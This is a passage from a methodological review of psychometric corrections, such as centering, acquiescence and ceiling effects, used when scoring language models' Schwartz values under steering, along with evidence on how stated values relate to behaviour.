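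Meyer and colleagues did not test values, but another of their results is directly relevant to Schwartz's questionnaires. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, the fewer reversed items a measure had, the more consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95. On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a common index of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, consistency was near zero. A high alpha on a value questionnaire with no reversed items is therefore weak evidence that a model has stable values.

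One possible fix is to keep the wording of the items and reverse the answer scale for half of them. Meyer and colleagues suggest this but haven't tried it, and they found that reversing the scale for every item does not help. Reversing half might work well against a preference for certain numbers. In the version that GESIS documents, 1 means "very much like me", so a model that favours low numbers will seem to endorse every value. Reversing half the scales would expose that preference, but not a preference for the words "like me".

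Researchers therefore need to measure the size and sign of the bias for each model, in the language and format of the actual test. When they study steering, they also need to measure both with and without it, because Meyer and colleagues tested only models in their default state. Suppose a questionnaire had reversed tradition items, such as one describing a person who finds traditions pointless, on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. An unsteered model averages 3 on the positive items and 4 on the reversed ones, so its acquiescence is 0 and its corrected score is 3. After steering, it averages 5 and 4, which gives an acquiescence of 1 and a corrected score of 4. The positive items alone show a gain of two points, but one of those points reflects only a greater tendency to agree.

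The remaining point may still not reflect a shift in priorities. Respondents also tend to describe themselves in socially desirable ways. Reversed items don't remove this tendency, because it makes people agree with the flattering item and disagree with its opposite, just as a real trait would. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites work in which this tendency shifted models' personality scores by up to 1.2 standard deviations. Most of Schwartz's ten values sound admirable, so a model that presents itself more favourably could score higher on nearly all of them, even on a perfectly balanced questionnaire.

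### Text with no statement to agree with

Acquiescence applies to free text only by analogy. A questionnaire item makes a claim that the respondent can accept or reject. A user who asks for help planning a family holiday makes no claim about tradition, so a reply that speaks warmly of tradition, novelty and security isn't agreeing with anything. Such a reply raises all the scores together, as acquiescence does, but the cause may be quite different, such as a longer reply or a more earnest tone. Free text also has no obvious counterpart to a reversed item, since a text that doesn't mention tradition has not rejected it.

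A bias measured on a questionnaire may also be a poor guide to what the same model writes. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire answers with scores based on how likely the model was to generate various responses. Items meant to measure the same thing received similar scores in the questionnaires, but the generation probabilities showed no such grouping.

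The analogy holds literally when the user proposes something, as in the question about whether Jacob should concentrate on becoming the top salesperson. It also holds literally for a judge model that has to say whether an answer favours a value, because the judge is answering a yes/no question and may tend towards yes or no regardless of content. Researchers could estimate that tendency by asking the judge in a separate prompt whether the same answer goes against the value, which would give a reversed pair of questions.

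## Subtracting each respondent's average

The usual correction for Schwartz's questionnaires is within-person centering, which subtracts a respondent's average over all values from each of their value scores. If two people both rate tradition 5, but one averages 4.5 over all values and the other averages 3, their centered scores for tradition are 0.5 and 2.

Schwartz recommends the correction because people use the answer scale differently and because behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. The second reason is more useful for steering because it applies regardless of what caused the high average.

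Under the scoring instructions at GESIS, researchers recode the answers so that higher numbers mean greater importance, then subtract the respondent's average over all the items from each value score:

centered score = value score − respondent's average

GESIS recommends centered scores for comparing the priorities of people or groups and for correlating a value with something else, such as voting. It recommends raw scores for studying how the values relate to one another and for regressions with several values as predictors, because those analyses already account for differences in scale use.

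Centering is so common that some software does it automatically. *Computing Personal Values Scores* (Corbelli, 2024) documents an R package that scores five questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory and centers the results by default. A researcher who scores a model's answers with the default settings will get relative scores, which shouldn't be compared with raw scores from another study.

### Variants of the correction

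The average can be taken over items or over values. *Rethinking vegetarianism* uses each participant's mean response to all the items, while *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* uses the mean rating over all the values. The two averages are the same if every value has the same number of items. But in the 21-item questionnaire, universalism has three items and the other values have two, so universalism counts for slightly more in the item average. If steering raised universalism alone by 2 points, its centered gain would be 1.80 with the value average and 1.71 with the item average. The difference is small, but a researcher comparing ten steering vectors should avoid it by averaging over values.

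Schwartz describes another method as the most frequent one, which is to enter each respondent's average as a covariate. Centering takes one point off a value score for every point of elevation. With a covariate, the data determine how much to take off:

adjusted score = value score − b × (respondent's average − average of all respondents)

For a value that nearly everybody rates highly, b may be well below 1. Suppose respondents whose elevation is one point higher typically rate benevolence half a point higher. Someone who fits that pattern and whose elevation is one point above average will get an average benevolence score after the covariate adjustment, but centering will put them half a point below average.

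This flexibility can make the results of steering experiments misleading, because researchers would estimate b from ordinary differences between conversations and then apply it to a rise that the steering caused. If b is 0.5 and steering raises every value by one point, the adjustment removes only half of that rise, and the target value still appears to gain 0.5 points.

Some researchers also divide each centered score by the standard deviation of the respondent's own scores, so that everyone's answers are equally spread out. Schwartz objects that this multiplies the effects of error. He also regards differences in spread as real, because some people distinguish more sharply between their values than others do. In steering studies, the division can hide the size of a shift, which is what researchers want to know. Suppose a model rates all ten values 4, and one steering method raises tradition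 to 4.2 while another raises it to 6, with no other changes. Both methods get the same score, because tradition ends up exactly three standard deviations above the model's average in each case.

A simpler option is to compare the target value with the mean of the other values. This contrast contains the same information as the centered score but leaves the target out of the average. With k values,

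contrast = centered score × k / (k − 1)

For ten values, a centered score of 0.9 corresponds to a contrast of 1.

Value scores from text may need to be divided by their total instead of having their mean subtracted. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, the adjusted text scores for the ten values add up to about 1, so they appear to be shares of a total. Shares make sense when scores grow in proportion to the length of the text. The average raw text scores were 28.5 for benevolence and 2.7 for tradition, and the mean of all ten was 9.2. If every story became twice as long with the same mix of values, all the scores would double. Tradition's score after subtracting the mean would then fall from −6.5 to −13, although its share of the total would not change.

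### What centering does to a target gain

Suppose steering raises every value by g, the general rise, and raises the target value by a further amount s. With k values in all:

raw target gain = g + s

change in elevation = g + s/k

centered target gain = (g + s) − (g + s/k) = s(1 − 1/k)

change in contrast = (g + s) − g = s

The general rise cancels out of both the centered gain and the contrast. The centered gain is a little smaller than s because the average that the researcher subtracts includes the target. This shortfall depends on the number of values, at 10 per cent with ten and about 5 per cent with 19, so the contrast is easier to compare between questionnaires. Centering also makes each off-target value appear to fall by s/k, because centered scores must add up to zero.

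The table applies this subtraction to three invented cases. Each case has ten values, and in each the raw score for tradition rises by 1. On Schwartz's circle, tradition's neighbours are conformity, security and benevolence, and the values most opposed to it are self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.

| Change in raw scores | Tradition | Three neighbours | Three opposed values | Other three | Elevation | Centered gain for tradition |
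|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values rise | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Only tradition rises | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Neighbours rise, opposed values fall | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

Centering works in the top row, where the model endorses everything more strongly and its tradition score doesn't rise. But it gives the same tradition score to the models in the other two rows, which are quite different. When only tradition rises, it gains 1 point relative to stimulation, and conformity gains nothing. When the neighbouring values rise too, tradition gains 1.5 points relative to stimulation and conformity gains 1, so the model should also become more likely to recommend following a rule over trying something new. The contrast is 1 in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish them either. Researchers therefore need to publish the changes for all ten values.

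The derivation assumes that all off-target values move by the same amount, but Schwartz's theory predicts that they won't. If the three neighbours rise by 0.5 and the opposed values don't change, elevation rises by 0.25 and the centered gain for tradition drops to 0.75. The correction treats part of the predicted effect on the neighbours as a general rise. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, found a related problem in simulated data. Centering recovered more accurate value scores when the answers contained a common component, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concluded that both centering and not centering can cause bias, depending on the conditions.

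A sensible approach is to report both raw and centered scores, as *On being better than average in values* does for people. That study uses raw scores for the absolute importance of values and centered scores for their relative importance, and its results were highly consistent across the two. For a steered model, the two could easily differ, and the difference would show how much of the gain on the target value came from a general rise across all values.

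### False shifts at the top of the scale

For g to cancel, every score must also be able to rise by g. Questionnaire ratings stop at 6, and many are near 6 before g is added. When Schwartz tested different answer scales, respondents used the positive side more often, so he gave that side more answer options.

Suppose steering adds 1.5 points to every value's score, without favoring the target, up to a maximum of 6. The table shows the results when the target starts well below the other nine values and when it starts well above them.

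| Starting position | Target | Other nine | Elevation | Centered target | Centered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target low | 2.0 → 3.5 | 5.5 → 6.0 | 5.15 → 5.75 | −3.15 → −2.25 | +0.9 |
| Target high | 5.5 → 6.0 | 3.5 → 5.0 | 3.70 → 5.10 | +1.8 → +0.9 | −0.9 |

In the top row, the target rises by the full push, while the other values reach the top of the scale after half a point. The centered gain is +0.9, the same as when only the target rose by 1, even though the steering pushed every value equally. In the bottom row, the target reaches the top of the scale, so the same push looks like a shift away from it. Using the contrast doesn't help, since it changes by +1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row.

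The values are in the same order in both rows, with the high target first and the low target last. Checking the ranks is therefore a useful safeguard, though less so as more values reach 6 and tie.

Pushes of this size are realistic. Han and colleagues' vectors raised questionnaire scores by an average of 2.44 points, and a value that starts above 3.56 cannot rise that much. The limit can also reduce the effect of a push on values with lower averages, because it applies to each item. A value with one item rated 3 and another rated 6 averages 4.5, and a push of 1.5 points raises that average only to 5.25 because the second item is already at the maximum.

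The effect will probably favour some values over others. GESIS lists average ratings from 54,673 people in 29 countries, ranging from 3.10 for an item about being rich to 4.97 for one about treating everyone equally. If a model with those averages raised every rating by 1.5 points, the first would reach 4.60, but the second would stop at 6, the top of the scale. Wealth would appear to have gained almost half a point on equality. Steering toward power will therefore tend to look more successful than steering toward universalism, even if both vectors only raise all ratings.

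Detection counts also have an upper limit. Abbo and Belpaeme's detector already found universalism after 789 of the 1,000 baseline replies, so steering could add at most 211 detections, less than half the number it could add for tradition.

Researchers can test for this by counting the answers at the top of the scale before and after steering, and by repeating the experiment with weaker steering. A centered gain that appears even when few answers reach 6 is much harder to explain as a ceiling effect. A generic-values control would also help. If it pushes scores as strongly as the steering does, from the same starting scores, it should produce the same false shift, which researchers can then subtract.

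### Centered scores from language models

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) tested six language models that are now old, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1. They gave each model the 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of 19 values, in a single conversation. They repeated this 300 times for each of five prompts, at two temperatures. To rank the values, they centered each conversation's value scores by subtracting the average of all its items.

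One prompt contained only the instructions for the questionnaire. Three others asked the model to answer as a person with a particular name, a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or a character it had invented earlier. The fifth, which Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, steered the model by asking it to answer as a person with one of the values, using a description from a different questionnaire, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

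The human comparison data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. With value anchors, the models' average ranking of the 19 values correlated with the human ranking at 0.75 to 0.85. The anchors covered all the values, so their direct effects should largely cancel in these averages and leave each model's general order of priorities. Correlations for many other combinations of model and prompt also exceeded 0.8. The clear exception was GPT-4 with no persona, which ranked obeying rules first and caring for loved ones eighteenth, while people ranked them sixteenth and first.

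A model's average ranking can look human even if no single conversation is coherent. To test coherence, Rozen and colleagues computed the correlations between values across conversations and drew a map on which highly correlated values lie close together. For people, this map is roughly Schwartz's circle. They rotated each model's map to best fit the human one, then added up the squared distances between matching values, so 0 would be a perfect match. The totals were 0.10 to 0.23 with value anchors, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 with the plain questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues mention centering only for the rankings, which fits GESIS's advice to use raw scores for such maps. According to Borg and Bardi, centering doesn't seem to change these maps much.

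The value anchors worked because they changed the scores of more than one value. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance from it. The scores formed a smooth wave around the circle in every model except the smaller Gemma 2. This resembles the case in which the scores for tradition and its neighbours rise and those for its opposites fall.

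A general rise in scores can't explain the wave, because Rozen and colleagues shifted each response's scores to put the anchored value at zero before averaging over the 19 anchors. This removes elevation just as centering does. Every value also appears once at each distance from an anchor, so a value that scores high under every prompt can't create the pattern either. The wave is good evidence that naming one value in a prompt changes the relative order of questionnaire answers. It doesn't show how the same models would advise a user, and a model that knows what traditional people are like could produce it by role-playing one.

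However, the wave shows how anchors differ from one another, not from the unanchored prompt, and Rozen and colleagues print only centered average scores, so their results don't show how much of the raw rise in an anchored value was part of a general rise across all values. Someone could calculate this from the 300 sets of answers per prompt that they released.

Their results for GPT-4 also show how centering can hide a ceiling. When the prompts gave only a name and the temperature was 0, five values tied for first place with a centered score of 0.66. GPT-4 probably gave all 15 items for these values the same rating in every conversation. If so, that rating must have been 5 or 6, because a lower one would put the lowest-scoring value below the bottom of the scale. Steering toward any of the five values could not have raised its rating if it was already 6, but could have raised it by one point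 if it was 5. The raw averages would show which rating GPT-4 gave.

### Who the respondent is

In a survey of people, each person fills in one questionnaire, so it is obvious who the respondent is. *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias* (Fischer, 2004) reviews corrections that use the average of an individual, a group or a whole culture. For a language model, the respondent could be a single response, a conversation, all the answers to one prompt, or all the answers under one steering condition.

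Rozen and colleagues treat each conversation as a person. They contrast this with early studies that treated a whole model as an individual. Kovač and colleagues challenged that assumption in 2023 by showing that the values ChatGPT expressed depended heavily on context. Treating a conversation as one respondent is reasonable for a questionnaire because the model's earlier answers are part of its input when it gives the later ones.

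If every response has a score for every value, researchers get the same average target gain whether they center each response and then average, or average first and then center the whole condition. The two methods agree because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

Researchers must calculate separate averages for the steered and unsteered answers. If they treat the model as one respondent and subtract a single average from both conditions, the target value's measured gain still includes any general rise in scores. For example, if all values rise by 1, the target still appears to gain 1.

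The opposite mistake is to center each value on its own average over all the replies in a condition. Tradition then averages zero with and without steering, so the target gain is zero whatever the steering did. Moeller (2015), in *A word on standardization in longitudinal studies*, warns against this kind of comparison in research that measures the same people repeatedly. Researchers can't learn anything by comparing averages that they have already set to zero. Within-person centering likewise sets elevation to zero in every condition, so researchers need the raw scores to tell whether steering raised it.

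The unit does matter for other statistics. Suppose one reply mentions two values and another mentions ten, and each mentions tradition once. The average share for tradition is 30 per cent if each reply counts as a respondent, but 17 per cent if the researcher pools the replies. Correlations between values also require many separate respondents, and 300 conversations with a model aren't necessarily equivalent to interviews with 300 people. When Rozen and colleagues used the plain questionnaire, their models' answers barely varied from one conversation to the next. For the larger Gemma 2 model at temperature 0, the scores for some values didn't vary at all, so the researchers couldn't calculate the correlations.

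Sampling settings also help define the respondent. When Gemini 1.0 Pro answered under different names, it ranked caring for close others 3rd of 19 values at temperature 0 and 13th at temperature 0.7. If a steering experiment changed the temperature between conditions, researchers could wrongly attribute a difference like this to the steering.

For measuring target gains, it is best to treat each steering condition as a respondent and keep the model, questions, prompt wording and temperature the same as in the unsteered condition. Researchers can then repeat the comparison with several prompt wordings to see how much the centered gain varies.

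The sets of answers being compared should also cover the same items. Suppose a model rates power 1 and the other nine values 5. Its average is 4.6, and its centered score for tradition is +0.4. If steering makes it refuse the power items and changes nothing else, its average rises to 5 and its centered score for tradition falls to 0. Corbelli's package ignores missing answers by default, so it would produce this false shift without warning.

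## Whether the removed average is style or substance

Within-person centering sets every respondent's elevation to zero. This removes a nuisance if elevation only reflects how people use the answer scale, but it discards real information if elevation also reflects how much they care about values. Value researchers disagree about which is the case, and the same question arises when steering raises all of a model's scores together.

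### The case for scale use

Schwartz's correction assumes that people can prefer different values but that one person cannot have more values than another, as He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues (2014) put it in *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*. If so, a high average over all the values can only come from the way a person uses the scale.

The premise fits the definition of values as priorities, since nobody can rank all ten values near the top. But the questionnaires ask for ratings, and Schwartz writes that ranking measures a value's relative importance and rating measures its absolute importance. If a rating of 5 means that tradition matters a lot in absolute terms, it is unclear why the average of ten such ratings should mean nothing. Rudnev observes in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* that the correction is tied to the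 definition of values, so data alone can't settle the dispute.

Schwartz has some evidence that the average isn't just flattering self-description. His proposal for the survey, published in the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), cites research from Finland and Israel in which people's tendency to claim admirable qualities was unrelated to their tendency to call values important. According to He and colleagues, the same research suggested that centering mainly removes scale bias and removes very little content.

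### General value-guidedness

Borg and Bardi think a person's average rating can reflect how much values guide that person in general, which they call general value-guidedness. Somebody who gives every value a low rating, for example, may not care much about any of them as guiding principles. Borg and Bardi looked for general value-guidedness in six samples from Britain, the United States, Iran and Europe as a whole.

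The first principal component, the largest single pattern of difference between respondents, correlated with their average ratings at .978 to .995 across the six samples. Centering therefore removes this pattern. The correlation is weak evidence about what causes the pattern, because it appears whenever most of the values correlate positively with one another, and both scale use and value-guidedness would make them do so.

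Borg and Bardi also drew maps of the values from raw and centered scores. A statistic called stress measures how badly the distances on such a map reproduce the correlations, with 0 for a perfect fit. When they forced the ten values onto an exact circle, centering lowered the stress in every sample, from .101 to .045 in the largest. When they allowed the values to fall anywhere on the map, centering raised the stress slightly in every sample. The better fit to a circle is consistent with both sides of the dispute, since neither a real interest in values of every kind nor a habit of ticking high numbers would have a position on the circle.

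The best evidence for value-guidedness comes from the largest sample, 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Borg and Bardi expected people with strong guiding principles to report greater well-being, because a sense of meaning in life may depend on such principles. The table gives some of the correlations they found.

| Survey question | Average rating of all values | Self-direction, raw | Self-direction, centered | Tradition, raw | Tradition, centered |
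|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of direction in life | .22 | .23 | .11 | .06 | −.07 |
| Optimistic about the future | .21 | .22 | .10 | .02 | −.11 |
| Positive about oneself | .24 | .23 | .09 | .04 | −.12 |
| Energy in the past week | .17 | .18 | .09 | −.01 | −.13 |
| General health | .14 | .18 | .11 | −.10 | −.22 |
| Meets friends and relatives often | .09 | .11 | .07 | −.07 | −.14 |
| Religiousness | .11 | −.03 | −.13 | .33 | .30 |
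| Attends religious services | .07 | −.06 | −.13 | .27 | .26 |

The average rating predicts a sense of direction about as well as the raw self-direction score does, and centering halves the correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction. Religiousness, however, correlates with tradition in particular, and centering hardly changes that correlation. Borg and Bardi conclude that routinely discarding the average is premature, but they leave open whether researchers should center.

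These correlations are modest, since .22 corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variance. A bigger problem is that respondents reported their own well-being in the same survey. They answered the questions about optimism and feeling positive on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", so acquiescence alone could link those answers to high ratings of values. Acquiescence can't explain all the correlations, because the question about a sense of direction used a different scale and had a similar correlation. But people who like to present a positive picture of themselves would probably score high on that question too.

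The average did much worse on the two questions about what people do, correlating at only .07 with attending services and .09 with meeting friends. Borg and Bardi had expected value-guidedness to matter less there, so the result doesn't contradict them. But the idea still lacks a behaviour that the average predicts well, which a claim about a steered model would need.

### A manner of self-presentation

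In *Self-presentation styles in self-reports*, He and Van de Vijver (2015) surveyed a representative Dutch sample three times over five years. They extracted one general factor from response styles (preferences for extreme, middling or socially desirable answers), another from personality scores, and a third from ratings on an older list of values, the Rokeach Value Survey. All three factors loaded positively on one further factor, which He and Van de Vijver interpret as self-presentation. *A general response style factor*, another Dutch study, likewise describes the factor that response styles share as a communication filter that moderates self-reports.

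He and Van de Vijver advise against correcting for response styles. If style, personality and values overlap, subtracting the style also removes some of the personality and values. However, their result also raises a problem for Borg and Bardi, because it ties the general value factor to a broad manner of self-presentation that isn't specific to values. It is also in some tension with the Finnish and Israeli research, since socially desirable answering contributed to the shared factor.

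Their advice is hard to apply to steering. In the Dutch data, self-presentation only slightly affected the relationships between psychological variables, so leaving it in did little harm. In a steered model, however, a general rise in scores across all values can account for the entire gain on the target value.

Centering may not remove all of the style. Using data from other surveys, He and colleagues compared countries' average value scores with measures of acquiescence and social desirability. Acquiescence explained, on average, 18.9 per cent of the variance in the raw scores and 10.5 per cent after they subtracted each country's mean. For social desirability, the figure rose from 10.0 to 13.9 per cent. The subtraction thus removed less than half of the acquiescence and none of the social desirability. Individuals may differ from countries, but the result is a reason not to treat centered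 scores as free of style.

He and colleagues also describe a study by Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen that checked ratings against behaviour. People in southern Europe tended to agree with survey statements more than people in western Europe did. They also reported liking products more and being readier to buy them, but the researchers found no matching difference in actual purchases. The high ratings in that case were mostly style, and establishing this required an outside record of what people did.

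### Two sources in one average

The preprint of *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values* also reports that, in Rudnev's simulation, raw (uncentered) scores were biased when the component common to all the values varied a lot compared with the specific values, and when the values correlated negatively with one another. Positive correlations had the opposite effect and made centering riskier than using raw scores.

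A little algebra shows why. Let c be what a respondent's style adds to every rating, s the true importance of one value to that respondent, and s̄ the average of s over all the values. Then:

raw score = s + c

elevation = s̄ + c

centered score = s − s̄

As a measure of s, the raw score is wrong by c and the centered score is wrong by s̄. Which error is larger depends on how much c and s̄ vary between respondents. If there are k values, each s has a variance of 1 and any two correlate at r, then

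variance of s̄ = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For ten uncorrelated values, centering gives more accurate scores when the variance of c exceeds 0.10. This threshold rises to 0.28 if the values correlate at 0.2 and falls to 0.01 if they correlate at −0.1, in which case centering is almost always better.

General value-guidedness is variation in s̄, and response style is variation in c. A questionnaire measures only the sum of s̄ and c, so neither the principal components nor the maps could have separated them. Rudnev lists several interpretations of the common component, including response style, social desirability and an overall level of motivation, and notes that nobody has proved that any one of them is its only source. He concludes that researchers need a theory of what the common component is in their own setting.

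That conclusion concerns the absolute importance of a value. A priority is the difference between s and s̄, which the centered score measures exactly in this statistical model, however large c and s̄ are. Whether the average is style or substance therefore matters for claims that steering has increased the importance a language model gives to tradition in absolute terms, or to values in general, but not for claims that it has shifted the language model's priorities. The statistical model also assumes that style adds the same amount to every value's rating, which is impossible when some ratings are already near the top of the scale.

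### What a general rise could mean in a model

When steering raises all the scores together, either term in elevation may have changed. A change in c would be a change in how the model words its answers. For example, a model choosing a supplier for a company might now praise loyalty, fairness and safety at length but still pick the cheapest one. A change in s̄ would mean that values influence the decision more, so that the model gives up some savings to keep an old promise or avoid an unsafe product. All ten values could gain influence without changing their order.

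Recent research gives some reason to suspect that the average reflects wording, although it mostly compares behaviour with particular values or traits, not with the average. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that the stated values of six models matched their value-informed actions poorly, and that the mismatch varied by value, culture and topic. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) objects that the study had no human comparison, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than people. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) adds that such tests use multiple choice and prompts that already mention values, which limits what they reveal about open conversation.

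Lakerveld (2026), in *Exploring the value-action gap*, gave open models moral dilemmas built around Schwartz's values. One question asked how strongly the model agreed with a value, and another offered six actions, three in line with the value and three against it, in mild, moderate and strong versions. When the models had no persona, 35.8 per cent of the stated values were rated "strongly agree", but the most common action, chosen 32.1 per cent of the time, was the mild one in line with the value. A habit of using strong wording would produce this pattern. But the comparison assumes that the steps on the two scales match, and a model could hold a value firmly and still find the strong action disproportionate.

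Response style can distort the measured gap between value and action. Lakerveld also told the models to answer as people with moderate cultural and political views. For Qwen3.6 27B, this cut the average distance between value and action from 0.64 to 0.38, on a scale that goes up to 2. But for Gemma 4 31B, moderate personas slightly reduced how often value and action agreed in direction. The moderate personas chose more answers near the middle, and two such answers are close together even if they are unrelated.

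*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* also used its generation probabilities, from eight open models and 104 real queries, to rank the ten values. Two versions of Schwartz's questionnaire had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with each other, but only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking from the probabilities. Elevation can't explain the gap, since it doesn't affect ranks. Prompts can also change what a model reports without changing what it is likely to write. When the prompt gave the models a demographic persona, their questionnaire scores shifted much as real people's would, but the probabilities showed no such shift.

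Self-reports sometimes predict behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. They measured broad personality traits and also asked about each model's attitudes and intentions towards the specific behaviour, such as flipping cards carefully in a gambling task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about the same as in people. The broad traits predicted almost nothing, much as *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had found. An average over ten values is at least as broad as a personality trait, so it may also be a poor predictor.

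What models report about themselves can also be negatively correlated with how they behave. On the implicit-bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link between self-reports and behavior largely disappeared for sycophancy. Part of the agreement within a conversation seems to come from the model's earlier answers, which are still in its input when it acts.

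Kocielnik and colleagues also checked their main results with difference scores. Each task had two opposed policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, so subtracting one policy's score from the other's cancelled any tendency to rate everything highly (elevation). The main results held up, so the predictive part of the self-reports doesn't depend on elevation. The check doesn't show whether elevation would predict anything by itself.

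### Testing elevation against behaviour

To find out whether the removed average is style or substance, researchers would check whether elevation predicts choices, refusals or actions in tasks that mention no value. They would first score all ten values without steering and with steering at several strengths. In separate conversations, they would then give the model practical tasks in which one option costs more but serves a value. For example, a courier with a clean inspection record might cost more than one with several failures, or a family's usual caterer might cost more than a new one. The task descriptions would include these facts without labelling them as safety or tradition.

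To test whether the removed average is style or substance, tasks have to set a value against something else, such as money, time or convenience. A conflict between two values isn't enough, because a model that gives more weight to both tradition and stimulation may choose between them as it did before. The tasks also have to cover all ten values so that a change in one isn't mistaken for a general change.

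Some tasks should also include a more expensive option that doesn't serve any value, such as an identical product from a shop that charges more. Otherwise, a model that has only become careless about prices would look more guided by values. The table shows three hypothetical results with the same rise in elevation.

| Interpretation | Average value rating | Picks the costlier option when it serves a value | Picks the costlier option when it serves none |
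|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of wording | 4 → 5 | 40% → 40% | 5% → 5% |
| Values count for more | 4 → 5 | 40% → 60% | 5% → 5% |
| Price counts for less | 4 → 5 | 40% → 60% | 5% → 25% |

If elevation measures value-guidedness, stronger steering that raises the average rating should also produce more choices of the kind in the middle row. The model should answer with only the option or action, because habits of wording in an explanation could also affect the score.

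Steering by prompt complicates the test because the instruction names a value even if the task doesn't. A model may choose the caterer with the long history only because it recognises which choice fits the instruction. Activation vectors avoid naming the value, but they can also make a model follow instructions more closely in general, as Han and colleagues found. Such a model might pick the cheapest courier more often when the user asks for a low price, which would hide a real increase in the weight it gives to values.

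Refusals need particular care as an outcome because declining a risky request may serve security or conformity, while helping with it may serve stimulation or self-direction. A model that gave more weight to all ten values would therefore not necessarily refuse more often, and a rise in refusals might only mean that the model had become more cautious.

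## What scores that sum to a constant can show

Subtracting elevation, whatever it measures, leaves value scores that add up to zero for every respondent. Psychologists call scores ipsative if they sum to the same constant for everyone, so that one can rise only if another falls. Raymond Cattell coined the word in 1944 from the Latin for "self" to describe measurements that have meaning only relative to one person (Abdi, 2022, *Ipsative Data*).

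Tests of this kind existed before the word "ipsative". The *Study of Values*, by Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon, measured six values with ipsative scores. Its 1931 manual warned that the scores did not show a person's total "value energy", and added that the lowest value of someone whose values were all strong might be more intense than the highest value of an apathetic person. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, quotes that warning and works out the mathematics behind it.

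Centered scores are therefore ipsative, and so are shares of value mentions, which sum to 100 per cent. Forced-choice tests also produce ipsative scores under traditional scoring. The user profiles in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* are ipsative too. They come from questionnaires completed by 959 Americans and express each of 19 values relative to the person's own average. Such a profile can show a user's top priority, but not which of two users cares more about tradition.

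### What the constant sum does to correlations

Call the scores x₁ to xₖ and their constant sum c. A constant doesn't vary with anything, so

cov(x₁, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) = cov(x₁, c) = 0

The left side is the variance of x₁ plus its covariances with all the other values. The variance is positive, so those covariances must add up to a negative number of the same size. The same is true of every value, which means that each row of the covariance matrix sums to zero. If all the values have the same variance, dividing by it gives

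average correlation between values = −1 / (k − 1)

The average correlation between centered scores is −.11 for ten values, −.06 for 19 and −1 for two. A study that scored only tradition and stimulation, and centered them on their joint average, would find a perfect negative correlation between them even if the original scores were unrelated.

Clemans also proved that if the raw scores have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation, every pair of ipsative scores correlates at exactly −1/(k − 1). After centering, ten values that all correlated at .6 and ten that were unrelated would therefore have the same correlations, about −.11. A correlation of −.1 between centered scores for tradition and stimulation is thus no evidence that the two values conflict. Differences between pairs are more informative. The theory predicts that tradition will correlate much more negatively with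 stimulation than with conformity, and centering doesn't create such differences when the raw variances and correlations are equal.

The constant sum also complicates factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many scores. Anyone who knows nine of ten centered scores can calculate the tenth, so the covariance matrix is singular (it has no inverse), and the usual maximum-likelihood method can't run. Principal component analysis still runs, but its components tend to contrast one group of scores with another. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) compares ratings with ipsative scores from 610 people on 16 workplace traits. The ratings had an average correlation of .22 and produced separate components for dominance and agreeableness. The ipsative scores had an average correlation of −.07, and one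 of their components contrasted drive with agreeableness. Schwartz's theory predicts contrasts of this kind between values, but finding one in centered scores is weak support for the theory because the constant sum can also produce them.

Special methods can recover the original factors. Ximénez Gómez and Calderón Carvajal (2012), in *El análisis factorial de datos ipsativos*, tested one on simulated data with three factors. The method recovered the factors almost perfectly from centered scores when they fitted three, but when they fitted only two, the index of agreement with the true factors fell to between .74 and .88, compared with .96 to .98 for raw scores. The method is therefore risky when a researcher doesn't know how many factors to expect.

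Ipsative scoring also changes reliability estimates. In Brown and Maydeu-Olivares's data, the median Cronbach's alpha was .84 for the ratings and .72 for the ipsative scores. Psychologists disagree about whether alpha underestimates or overestimates the reliability of ipsative tests. For centered ratings, some drop in alpha may be an improvement, because acquiescence raises alpha on questionnaires without reversed items. But centering also spreads an error in one score to the others. If a value detector overstates stimulation by 1 point, the centered score for each of the other nine values falls by 0.1.

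Correlations with outside measures are subject to a similar constraint:

centered covariance = raw covariance − average raw covariance over all the values

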